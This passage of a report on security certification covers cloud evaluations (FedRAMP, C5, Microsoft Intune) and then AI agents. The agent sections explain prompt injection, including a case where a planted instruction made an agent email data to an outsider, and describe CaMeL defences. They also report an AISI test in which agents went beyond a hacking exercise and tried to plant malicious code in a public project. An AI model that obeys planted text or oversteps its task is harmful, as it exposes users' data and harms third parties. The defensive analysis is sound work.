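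TR 19791 covers only the middle step. It extends the Common Criteria so that evaluators can examine the operational environment too. The owner writes a System Security Target, which lists the unacceptable risks and the protections against them. These can include software, locked rooms, staff rules and agreements with outside companies. The owner can also divide a large system into security domains, each with its own policies, so that evaluators can examine each domain separately. Evaluators can reuse certificates for the products inside the system.

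For the payroll file server, this would close the gap the product certificate left. The company's promise to keep strangers off its network would become a protection in the System Security Target, and evaluators would test it on the company's network. They might try to connect an unknown laptop and check whether anyone noticed.

The work continues through the life of the system:

| Phase | Main security work |
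|---|---|
| Development and integration | The owner assesses risks and writes the System Security Target, evaluators examine the system, and the official decides whether to authorise it |
| Installation | The organisation tests the protections that depend on the site and retests the others there |
| Operation | Staff collect and assess records, and watch for minor changes |
| Modification | The owner reviews major changes, and the affected protections are tested and evaluated again |

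A weakness of this order is that the official authorises the system at the end of the first phase, but the site's own protections are not tested until installation. An official who followed the table literally would accept the risk before anyone knew whether protections such as door locks worked. A sensible official would make the authorisation conditional on the later tests.

The owner must also periodically reassess both the risks and the system's ability to deal with them. If an office manager plugs in an access point for visitors after the evaluation, staff could therefore find it at the next reassessment, or earlier if they are monitoring the network. But, as with ITSEC's system evaluations, each customer has to pay for a result that nobody else can reuse. In 2010 ISO/IEC thought it unlikely that many organisations would undertake such evaluations until someone had formalised an approach.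 It published the document as a technical report and hoped to turn it into a full standard after more experience.

Evaluating a whole system has a clear advantage for general-purpose products, because their use is known once they are part of something like a hospital's appointment system. ISO/IEC expects an operational system to serve specific needs and to have a single owner who controls it. Evaluators can then ask whether a particular disclosure would harm this hospital's patients. The advantage shrinks if staff keep finding new uses for the system after the official has approved it.

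### Systems with more than one owner

The condition that a system has a single owner is often not met either. A city's traffic control may depend on the police, a telephone company and several transport operators, none of which can inspect or change the others' equipment. A service that runs on a cloud provider's computers has the same problem.

The ISO working group on security evaluation is addressing such cases in a project called ISO/IEC 27115. In September 2025 it put forward a first committee draft on evaluating complex systems, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025 V10* (2025). Six months later, in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026), it proposed splitting the project into three parts and changing the title to refer to a "system of systems":

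| Part | Purpose | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describing a system's security architecture | June 2027 |
| 2 | Evaluating a system described in this way | October 2028 |
| 3 | Writing reusable security profiles and combining them | April 2029 |

The order resembles Tinto's advice to start with the whole. Evaluators need an agreed description of the system before they can judge whether its parts fit together. Part 3 is meant to let people combine security profiles as well as products. The group also asked for nine more months to discuss technical issues in Part 1. Until Part 2 appears, an organisation whose system depends on several owners can use the descriptions in Part 1 to record who is responsible for what, but will have to find its own way to check that each owner meets those responsibilities.

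## Relying on a cloud platform that someone else runs and changes

Suppose the developer of the payroll file server stops selling it and offers a payroll service over the internet instead. The developer rents virtual machines from a cloud provider, installs its software on them and sells log-ins to hundreds of companies. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical machine usually runs many of them for different customers.

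Each customer ran its own copy of the old server on its own machine and chose when to update it. Customers of the service never receive a copy. The developer may not know which physical machine its software is running on, and strangers may be using the same machine. Both the developer and the provider can change their parts overnight.

Operators of US national security systems cannot do without a certificate, because a government policy cited by the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (2025) makes them buy commercial products that comply with NIAP's requirements.

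### What the laboratory can no longer pin down

Certification bodies, laboratories and vendors began working together on this problem under the name "CC in the Cloud". In a March 2022 draft, the group warned that customers would eventually recognise that a product evaluation "provides little assurance in a cloud environment", and listed the gaps that evaluators would have to fill (CC in the Cloud Technical Work Group, 2022).

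One problem is that the analysis is static. Evaluators need to know every component of the platform and every interaction between its layers, but in a cloud these details are often unknown and short-lived. The group held that this does not diminish security. That may be true of a well-run provider, but the laboratory lacks the details it would need to check.

The platform can also change without the target detecting it. Providers routinely retire old hardware, update firmware and replace operating systems. If a firmware update switched off a defence against side channels, the payroll software would still calculate salaries correctly, but its secrets would be easier to steal.

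Conventional evaluations assume that a single organisation controls the infrastructure, but cloud customers share it. The group was concerned about "guest escape", in which an attacker breaks out of one virtual machine and gains control of the software that runs them all. The attacker could then read data, such as payroll records, in another virtual machine's memory. The provider's staff are also a risk, because customers have to trust them far more than they trust the supplier of a product they run in their own building.

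Randomness is a less obvious gap. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so evaluators ask how a machine gathers randomness, for example from electrical noise in a chip. A vendor that rents a virtual machine often cannot answer, because only the provider or the chip maker knows. In 2013, Bernstein and colleagues broke the keys of cards whose randomness was poor. NIAP now requires the source of randomness to have a certificate from NIST, the US standards institute, according to *US NIAP Overview* (2025), a set of slides by NIAP's director, Rolf. Vendors can reuse the certificate in several evaluations, but it helps a cloud vendor only if the provider's machines use a certified source and the vendor can find out that they do.

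Finally, a buyer may not be able to get the platform that the laboratory tested, because each customer negotiates its own hosting agreement.

### The trusted platform

The group proposed a "trusted platform" as the solution. The laboratory collects evidence that other assessors have already produced about the layers beneath the target, instead of evaluating those layers again.

For the platform, the group suggested existing Common Criteria certificates, certificates for cryptographic modules, and information about the Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects keys and can record which software a machine started. For the provider's staff, who in effect administer the customer's system, it suggested government authorisations and certificates for the international standards on security management and supply chains.

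Some providers rent out bare virtual machines, others add an operating system and programming tools, and others sell finished applications. The group also thought that an application's evaluation might reuse results from the two layers below it. This resembles the composite evaluation of smart cards, except that the laboratory gets less detail about the platform, and the platform keeps changing.

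The group published the first public version of its *Guidance for Cloud Evaluations* in February 2024. It released version 1.1 a year later with changes requested by the German scheme, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *Common Criteria Certification for Cloud Services* (2025), and began revising it again in response to Australian comments. Canada, Australia and the United States have issued statements supporting the work. Common Criteria Portal's *CC in the Cloud* notes that the group does not qualify as an international technical community, the kind of body that writes shared Protection Profiles, though the board that develops the Common Criteria backs it. Its guidance can therefore influence evaluations only through the profiles and the national schemes.

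### FedRAMP, C5 and SecNumCloud

Three national schemes are the main candidates for evidence about a cloud provider.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, dates back to a December 2011 memorandum meant to help federal agencies adopt cloud services quickly and safely (Young, *FedRAMP Policy Memo*, 2024). FedRAMP takes its requirements from NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Independent assessors examine each service at the start and periodically afterwards (FedRAMP, 2025).

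C5 is a catalogue of criteria that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security introduced in 2016. Auditors write one of two types of attestation report. For a Type 1 report, they judge whether the provider's protections were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the protections worked over a period of months.

SecNumCloud is the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for cloud providers. Besides technical and organisational security, it covers the risk that a foreign government could use its own laws to obtain customers' data.

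### One assumption: the machine is in a locked room

Anyone with physical access to a server can remove its disks or attach a device to it. The Security Target for the old payroll server would therefore include the assumption that only authorised people could enter the server room, and the customer could check this in person by trying the door.

A customer of the payroll service cannot visit the provider's data centre. Suppose, however, that the provider has a FedRAMP authorisation. The assumption then has some evidence behind it:

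| What the assumption requires | Evidence from FedRAMP | What the customer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised people can reach the machine | An assessor examined the list of people with access, the entry controls and the entry logs | Nobody on the list misuses their access |
| The payroll service runs on a protected machine | The authorisation covers a defined set of facilities and services | The developer uses only those facilities and services |
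| The protection continues | The provider monitors its controls and assessors return periodically | Nothing important lapses between visits |

This is a large improvement on the isolated network assumed for Hikvision's cameras, because an outside assessor has examined the controls and dated the findings. A professional assessor is also likely to notice more than a small company inspecting its own servers.

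The assessor judged the provider's controls in general and did not examine the particular machine that holds the payroll. The provider usually chooses and pays the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest that affects Common Criteria laboratories. A C5 Type 1 report would be weaker evidence than a Type 2 report, because it could show that the entry system was well designed but not that the guards used it.

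The mapping does not help justify other assumptions. For example, profiles usually assume that the customer's administrators are competent and honest, which no assessment of the cloud provider can establish.

### Microsoft Intune

NIAP completed its first evaluation of a cloud service under its mobile device management profile in December 2024. The service was Microsoft Intune, which organisations use to control their employees' phones, for instance by setting a minimum password length or erasing a lost device. The evaluation also covered Company Portal, the app that carries out Intune's instructions on Android phones.

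The app has an ordinary version number, but the service was harder to identify. Microsoft (2024) explains in its Security Target that there is only one Intune service, which it continually updates at a fixed web address. It named the target of evaluation "Intune (2411)". In NIAP's profile, the evaluated configuration of such a service is a "snapshot" of the software and the operating system versions at the time of testing. However, customers could not stay on the snapshot once Microsoft updated the service.

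Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, counted as a trusted environment outside the target, as did the Azure services that check log-ins and store keys. For the underlying operating system, Windows Server 2019, Microsoft cited a Common Criteria certificate from June 2020 but described it in a footnote as covering Windows Server version 1909, a separate release. The certificate may cover both, but a buyer would have to look it up to find out.

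Microsoft copied the threats from NIAP's profile and its add-on module for phone agents, both written in 2019. The five threats are malicious apps, false commands from someone impersonating the server, eavesdropping, lost phones and stolen backups. None involves another customer of the same service or a dishonest Microsoft employee, although the cloud group had listed both dangers by 2022. Microsoft describes each customer's portion of the service as "logically isolated", but a laboratory following the profile has no such threat to judge that isolation against.

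The laboratory, Lightship Security, tested the service from February 2023 to December 2024. According to NIAP's *Validation Report for Microsoft Intune* (2024), the laboratory could not run every test by itself. Its staff did some of the work at Microsoft's offices in Redmond and some over video calls, and Microsoft emailed some evidence. NIAP approved these arrangements and took part in the sessions, which reduces the risk that Microsoft showed the evaluators something other than the real service. Still, evaluators who connect to a web address mostly have to trust the operator about which code is running, whereas they can compare an installed product's files with the developer's.

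Microsoft released several new versions during those 22 months. NIAP accepted that the earlier results applied to the final version because Microsoft had rerun its own tests on each release. The evaluation therefore relied heavily on the developer's testing, as the old Ratings Maintenance Phase did.

The laboratory searched for publicly known flaws on 17 December 2024, using 14 search terms, and found none that remained a problem. Neither the laboratory nor NIAP required a deeper search for this evaluation. NIAP's validators recommended penetration testing for cloud attacks that the profile does not address, but for this evaluation they relied on FedRAMP and on tests by a Defense Department "red team", a group that imitates attackers. NIAP does not describe what the red team tried or found. Microsoft's statement that Intune had no high-risk vulnerabilities, as FedRAMP defines them, covered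 only its government cloud, though Microsoft also offers Intune in its public cloud.

FedRAMP's evidence was at least recent. A letter of 26 November 2024, five weeks before NIAP issued its report, continued Azure Government's authorisation after that year's assessment. NIAP also used the FedRAMP documents, along with other papers from Microsoft, to help judge whether Intune met the requirements for secure updates. It warned customers that Azure's administrators, not their own, control updates to the server.

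Some of the laboratory's questions about applying the profile to a cloud service led to formal rulings, but others needed more discussion. The profile still permits certain communication settings that could create vulnerabilities. Applus+ Laboratories, which owns Lightship, says the profile mentioned clouds but had no cloud-specific requirements, which made exact conformance difficult. The certificate is good evidence that Intune's listed functions worked, since the laboratory tested them in detail. It is much weaker evidence of how Intune would withstand an attacker inside Azure, and NIAP relied on other people's tests for that.

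### When another platform is close enough

A developer may want to run the same service in several data centres or with several providers. If the laboratory had to repeat the whole evaluation for each platform, few developers would bother, so evaluators need a way to decide when two platforms are equivalent.

A provider's name is not enough to tell which of its services a C5 attestation covers. The 2025 C5 attestation for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covered 183 services. In January 2026, AWS opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which is physically and logically separate from its other regions, according to heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications*. AWS obtained a separate C5 Type 1 report for this cloud, covering 69 services.

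Suppose a laboratory tested the payroll service in an ordinary AWS region and the developer then moved the same software to the sovereign cloud, where the tools are familiar. The evaluator could not reuse the evidence about physical protection, because it concerns different buildings. The new report might not cover every service the payroll software uses, and because it is Type 1, it contains no evidence of how the controls performed over time. The evaluator would also need to check anything the software gets from the platform, such as randomness or key storage.

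The case for equivalence is much stronger when the same report covers both data centres and they use the same type of virtual machine and the same key storage. The laboratory could then reasonably accept its earlier results for password rules or access control and repeat only the tests that involve the platform. However, the evaluator's comparison may no longer hold if the provider later installs new processors in one of the data centres.

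### What NIAP and other schemes now require

NIAP turned some of this into policy soon after the Intune evaluation. Its Policy Letter 32, published on 1 February 2025, unusually refers to "services" as well as products. According to Applus+ Laboratories, a cloud environment beneath the target now needs a FedRAMP authorisation. A laboratory must also identify which requirements are likely to raise questions, so that NIAP can settle them before the evaluation begins. Where a profile makes it optional for both ends of a connection to prove their identity, both must now do so. The policy also covers remote testing, the evaluated configuration and searches for public vulnerabilities, according to Corsec's *Common Criteria Evaluations for Cloud-Based SaaS Products*.

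Some of the rules could be hard to meet. If the target relies on the platform for a security function, the platform must be on NIAP's list of certified products. Few operating systems are on the list, and Applus+ Laboratories notes that evaluating another one could take so long that the evaluated version would be out of date. A service built from a provider's own components may have no separate operating system to evaluate. NIAP will consider exceptions case by case, which is sensible while NIAP has little experience with clouds but makes the outcome less predictable for vendors.

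The FedRAMP requirement also makes it harder for countries to recognise each other's certificates. Germany and France have their own cloud schemes, and Applus+ Laboratories would like governments to recognise one another's schemes. Until they do, a vendor whose provider has only a German C5 report may not be able to use it as evidence in the United States.

Spain and France go beyond assessing the infrastructure and also evaluate cloud services, using faster national methods. Applus+ Laboratories has done more than 100 such evaluations in its Spanish laboratories. The company sells these evaluations, so it has reason to be enthusiastic, but it concedes that the approach has limitations. The number of evaluations shows that laboratories can do them routinely, but not how long the findings stay true.

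### FedRAMP is changing too

Since 2025 FedRAMP has been rebuilding the process NIAP now relies on. Its "20x" programme aims to replace costly, manually compiled documents with reporting driven by data from the service, according to the law firm Wiley's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (January 2026). FedRAMP's timetable for new rules on vulnerability detection and continuous monitoring runs from July 2026 into 2027.

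Automated reports could help evaluators, because a provider that reports every week whether its disks are encrypted gives fresher evidence than one that describes its encryption in a yearly document. But these reports suit some protections better than others, since a locked door is harder to measure than an encryption setting. An evaluator who mapped the payroll service's assumptions to the old documents would have to check whether the new reports still cover each assumption.

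*FedRAMP Compliance 2026*, by the consultancy Elevate Consult, reports that "FedRAMP Certification" is now the single official label for every authorisation, whether the provider took the older route or 20x. Two providers with the same label may therefore have supplied quite different evidence. Buyers may also confuse the label with a Common Criteria certificate, which concerns a different question, so an official who sees both still has to find out what each assessor examined.

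Anyone relying on the Intune certificate has to follow both NIAP's scheme and FedRAMP. NIAP's report is fixed as of December 2024, but FedRAMP can change its judgement of Azure at any time. If Azure lost its authorisation, the assumption that the platform is trustworthy would lose most of its support, even if Intune's code had not changed. Customers would learn of the loss from FedRAMP's public listing rather than from the certificate.

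## Writing a Security Target for a general-purpose AI agent

Microsoft could say what Intune was for, so NIAP had a list of functions to test even though the service kept changing. The developer of an AI agent cannot produce such a list. An agent combines a language model with tools such as a mailbox or a web browser. The model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The user types a request, the model works out the steps, and other software carries them out.

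Writing a Security Target for an agent shows which parts of the Common Criteria method still work. The example below is for an imaginary assistant that reads and sends email, browses the web, and writes and runs code. Its user is an accountant at a small company, and its developer advertises it for any office task.

An entry in the Security Target fits the evaluation method if the developer can state it exactly and an evaluator knows in advance what result to expect, as with a log-in. It fits only as an error rate if an evaluator can recognise a mistake but must expect some, as with face recognition. It does not fit if nobody can state the correct result in advance, or if it is an assumption that ordinary use would make false from the start.

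### Where the assistant ends

The developer could start from the application software profile that NIAP published in 2025, which covers office suites, PDF readers and phone apps. Under that profile, the target includes everything in the installation package but not the platform it runs on. The assistant's package would contain its mail and browser connections, its log, the software that checks permissions, and a sandbox, a sealed-off area for running code. But if the model runs on a provider's computers, it isn't in the package, and the developer could treat it as part of the environment and assume that it works, as a database company can do with its client software.

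That evaluation would cover very little of what the customer is buying. NIAP's core functionality rule would not help much, because it can only require profiles and modules that exist. The add-on modules that NIAP allows with this profile cover email clients, web browsers, file encryption, redaction tools, internet calls and VPN clients. A laboratory could evaluate the assistant as a mail program and as a browser, but it would have no module for how the assistant decides what to do with the mail.

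### The security problem

The developer can name the main assets without knowing what the accountant will ask the agent to do. They include emails, files, saved passwords and the ability to send email in the accountant's name. An attacker could misuse that ability without reading anything.

| Part | Entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Permission software, log and sandbox in a numbered release | Fits |
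| Boundary | A model that its provider changes without notice | Does not fit |
| Asset | Emails, files and saved passwords | Fits |
| Asset | The ability to act in the accountant's name | Fits |
| Threat | A stranger logs in or reads the network traffic | Fits |
| Threat | Code run by the assistant reads files outside the sandbox | Fits |
| Threat | A message makes the assistant act for its sender | Fits only as a rate, if the model has to resist it |
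| Threat | The assistant harms someone while carrying out a harmless request | Does not fit |
| Assumption | The laptop's operating system is trustworthy | Fits |
| Assumption | The accountant is neither hostile nor wilfully negligent | Fits |
| Assumption | Emails and web pages are only data | Does not fit |

The Common Criteria allow threats that have no attacker, such as an agent causing harm while carrying out a harmless request. The adverse action is difficult to specify, because the developer would have to describe it for every task the accountant might think of.

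### Objectives, requirements and tests

The standard catalogue already has a suitable requirement for many of the objectives. For example, the entry on failed log-ins lets the developer choose the number of attempts and the product's response. The developer might specify that five failed attempts lock the assistant for an hour, and the evaluator would test this by entering five wrong passwords.

| Objective | Requirement | Test | Verdict |
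|---|---|---|---|
| Only the accountant can log in | Lock for an hour after five failures | Enter five wrong passwords | Fits |
| Nobody can read the traffic | Encrypt every connection with a listed method | Offer the assistant each method in turn | Fits |
| The company can trace each action | Log every email, download and program run | Compare the log with the mail server's records | Fits |
| The assistant stays within its permissions | Open only the folders the accountant has chosen | Request a file from another folder | Fits |
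| Code cannot do damage | No network access, and a limit on time and memory | Run programs that try to exceed each limit | Fits |
| The assistant does not help with fraud | Refuse at least 99% of a defined class of requests | Send 300 such requests and grade the answers | Fits only as a rate |
| The assistant ignores instructions in its reading matter | Follow at most 1% of planted instructions | Plant instructions in emails and web pages | Fits only as a rate |
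| The assistant acts only as the accountant intends, in any task | No workable wording | No list of correct results | Does not fit |

The permission and sandbox limits apply even to code that nobody has written yet because, like a reference monitor's checks, they do not depend on a program's purpose.

The fraud requirement needs more preparation. By the rule of 3, the assistant would have to refuse all 300 requests to support a claimed failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. The laboratory would also need a written definition of the class of fraudulent requests, such as requests for messages that impersonate a bank, because two graders might disagree about a letter that a real bank might have commissioned. An assistant that refused everything would pass, so the developer should also claim a maximum refusal rate for honest requests, as makers of fingerprint readers do for false rejects.

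A rate cannot make the objective about intentions testable. If the accountant types "sort out my meetings for Thursday", the assistant might move two meetings and cancel a third. The accountant may not know whether that was right until they see the result, so an evaluator has nothing to compare it with. The developer could write a requirement from outside the catalogue, but that would not give the evaluator a correct result to compare against.

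A narrower requirement would fit, such as having the assistant show the accountant every email and send it only after the accountant clicks to approve it. An evaluator could test that no email is sent without that click. The accountant would then have to notice any problems, and someone who approves forty emails a day may stop reading them.

### Prompt injection

Suppose the accountant asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message from a stranger tells the assistant to forward the payroll file. The model receives the request and the message as one run of text, and it may act on both. This is prompt injection, in which the assistant treats text it was only supposed to read as an instruction.

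*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that holds its user's permissions and that an outsider can trick into using them. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions because "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a word or part of a word.

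SQL injection, the older attack in the NCSC's title, can be reliably prevented. In this attack, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the database a fixed command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never reads the contents as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that this works because database commands have a grammar that separates them from data, whereas ordinary language does not. The NCSC thinks that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

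This is why the assumption that emails are only data fails. An evaluator of an ordinary mail program can read the code that handles a message and check that none of it treats the text as a command. NIAP's application profile covers attackers who send "maliciously formatted input", but an injected sentence can be well formed. Rewording the assumption as "the model treats emails as data" doesn't help if the model is part of the target, because the Common Criteria forbid assumptions about the target itself.

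Prompt injection also lets a stranger direct the assistant by email without logging in, even if the assistant passes every password test.

A developer could still claim that the model usually resists, but the attacker's success rate depends on the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in a test on coding tasks, where attackers succeeded at least once 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate would rise to about 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so an evaluator could not have calculated them from the single-attempt rate. The requirement would have to state the number of attempts, and a stranger can send a hundred emails almost for free.

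Newer models resist prompt injection better, but the NCSC's advice does not depend on the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency recommends reducing both the risk and the possible damage, and says a language model may not suit a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Making the model's behaviour a claim

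One way to draw the boundary is to put the model inside the target of evaluation and claim that it behaves in certain ways. The laboratory then measures how often the model refuses to commit fraud or follows planted instructions. Only this design covers harm in the text itself, because the permission software treats a fraudulent email like any other.

ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), the abstract of a talk at the Common Criteria conference in Rome, suggests a long-term route in which technical communities would write additional packages of requirements for Protection Profiles to limit a model's variable output. According to the abstract, the Common Criteria are based on the idea that a given input always produces a predictable output, which language models do not guarantee. That overstates the obstacle, as the certification of fingerprint readers shows.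 A bigger difficulty is agreeing on a representative sample of office tasks.

Evaluators had not settled on an approach by October 2026. ISO/IEC 26160 may or may not produce functional requirements for AI, and the programme of ICCC (2026) included separate French, Italian and Japanese talks on evaluating AI products. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026) proposes a modular profile for machine-learning systems. Under this profile, the laboratory does conventional penetration testing aimed at AI-specific assets rather than concentrating on attacks against the model itself. That testing could reveal, for example, that an attacker can overwrite the model's weights, but it would provide less evidence about what the model does with an email from a stranger.

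### Treating the model as untrusted

The other way is to make no security claim about the model. The model only proposes actions, and ordinary software allows or refuses each one, as a reference monitor does for programs. The Rome abstract recommends this approach, at EAL2, for products that need a certificate now. The model is still part of the product but enforces nothing, and evaluators check that it cannot bypass or tamper with the "mediator" components around it.

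Laboratories know how to do this because they can read the mediator's code and list what it should refuse. The results also remain valid after retraining. But EAL2 is a modest level for this product, since it requires resistance only to attackers with basic attack potential. Common Criteria (2022) gives an example of an inconsistent Security Target that assumes very capable attackers but includes only a weak search for vulnerabilities. Professional criminals can email the accountant as easily as anyone else, so the developer would have reason to aim for a higher level.

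Simple permissions are also not enough. The assistant needs permission to open the payroll file and to send email, so it breaks no rule if it follows a planted instruction to open the file and email it. The mediator has to track whether the instruction came from the accountant or a stranger.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) keeps track of this. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL's parts work together. Suppose the accountant types, "Send the June accounts to the address in our auditor's last email."

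1. A planning model receives the request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the auditor's last email, extracts the address and sends the accounts there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the mailbox.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model returns the address as a value.
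4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it checks the labels against security policies, which are small functions that allow or deny the action.

An instruction planted in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't operate the mailbox. The planning model has already written the program, so the email can't add a step to it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, because the assistant can take only paths that the plan already contains.

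### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel jobs, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. None of the attacks that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded, but the models had to read and write nearly three times as much text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models and split each job among several agents. A coordinating agent receives the request and delegates parts of it, for instance to one agent for email and another for the calendar. The researchers ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement and counted how many succeeded:

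| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all exploited the connections between agents. In one demonstration, the researchers asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted instruction as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. The third agent sent Julie the summary and emailed it to an outsider.

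McCullough's two machines failed in the same way: they were secure until someone connected them. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any arrangement of two or more CaMeL agents that uses an untrusted source can fail like this, provided the agents can carry out a reasonable range of instructions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. A developer who certified a single-agent assistant and later divided it into a mail agent and a coding agent would therefore need a new evaluation of the connections, even if each agent passed separately.

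The zeros should be read with the same caution as a clean biometric test. By the rule of 3, 949 attacks without a success put the attack success rate below about 0.3%, but the rule assumes independent attacks. These attacks pair 97 tasks with 35 attack goals, so the same task or goal appears many times. GPT-5.5 also scored zero without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, since attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL may partly reflect incompetence, since it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks and an agent that often fails at its user's tasks will often fail at an attacker's too.

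CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to finish its program before any of the data has been read. If the auditor's email says that the accounts now go through a web portal, an unprotected assistant can change its plan, but a CaMeL assistant can use the portal only if its original plan allowed for that. A certificate would not reflect this loss, because an assistant that completed no tasks could still meet every security requirement.

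### What CaMeL's guarantee leaves out

The guarantee protects the plan but not every value that passes through it. Someone who sends a convincing email in the auditor's name can supply a false address without planting any instruction, and the plan will run as written. CaMeL relies on its policies to stop this. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the policies off for their experiments because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and affected the results. Their figures therefore measure how well CaMeL protects the plan, not whether it would catch a false address.

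The developer or the company has to write the policies, and the lack of a fixed purpose makes this difficult too. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that the assistant must never send a message to an untrusted recipient. That rule would block messages to both the false address and the real one, because both come from an email. The accountant could approve the address by hand, which would let the assistant complete the task, but the accountant would then have to judge whether the address is genuine.

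CaMeL's policies also examine one action at a time. A company might want every security incident to end with someone resolving it or passing it to a specialist, and a check on a single action can't express that. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by translating each plan into a finite set of states and using a standard verification program to check rules about the whole sequence before anything runs. If a plan could break a rule, the program returns the sequence that would break it, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it does not calculate how many times a loop will run. An evaluator can test rules in this form more easily than a model's behaviour, but someone still has to think of the rules.

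The labels also have weaknesses. CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, so if the accountant pastes a stranger's text into a request, it counts as the accountant's own. The interpreter can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a plan sets a value to "not urgent" and changes it only if an email contains the word "today". If the word is missing, the value keeps its trusted label even though it depends on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. A laboratory can find this kind of mistake by reading the interpreter's code, and a developer can repair it.

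Even if the interpreter contained no mistakes, email could still influence the outcome in permitted ways. A plan might be to book a hotel if the conference is going ahead and cancel the train if it isn't. A false email can determine which of the two actions the assistant takes, though it can't add a third. It can also distort a summary that the accountant relies on.

Narisetty and colleagues object more broadly that developers have mostly tested such systems with attacks written before the defence existed. Earlier tests of twelve defences that worked inside the model or filtered its text had mostly found attack success rates near zero. When researchers designed attacks against each specific defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Narisetty and colleagues also designed attacks against Progent, which checks each action against a list of privileges.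 Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the attacks designed to get around it did no better, at 2.6%. This is mildly encouraging for software that enforces rules outside the model, but the test used a small, weak model and one handwritten type of attack, and it did not cover CaMeL. Common Criteria evaluators would have to design attacks for the specific product they were evaluating, so a proper evaluation would supply some of the missing evidence.

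### When the environment is the whole internet

CaMeL prevents outsiders from adding steps to a plan, but it relies on the planning model to write an acceptable plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test that shows the risk of this reliance. AISI gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. A maintainer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

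The institute had included the internet in the agents' environment, so they did not break out of their sandbox. The accountant's assistant would also have internet access, and its developer could not list every website, company and person it might affect. The Security Target would not list those people's property as an asset unless the developer thought to include it.

AISI concluded that evaluators should limit in advance what an agent can do beyond its task, and that containment should not depend on the model's choices. In the Security Target, the developer could require the assistant to contact only websites on a list. This requirement suits a Security Target because an evaluator can test it by requesting an address that is not on the list and checking that the connection fails. But the accountant could no longer use the assistant to research an unfamiliar supplier.

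A compromise would let the assistant read any page but submit forms only to listed sites. An evaluator could test that too, but reading a page also sends information. If a planted instruction led the assistant to request a web address with salary figures in it, the site's owner would receive the figures. The developer would also need to control what goes into each address, for example with CaMeL's labels, and to have a policy stating which of the accountant's information each website may receive.

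## Assessing the developer's process and the system in use

A certificate for the accountant's assistant could cover its permission software, log and sandbox, but not how the developer trains next month's model, checks its training data or responds to reported flaws. Other schemes assess either how an organisation works or how a system performs in the setting where people use it, so they can still apply after the version changes.

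### Thirteen principles for the life of an AI system

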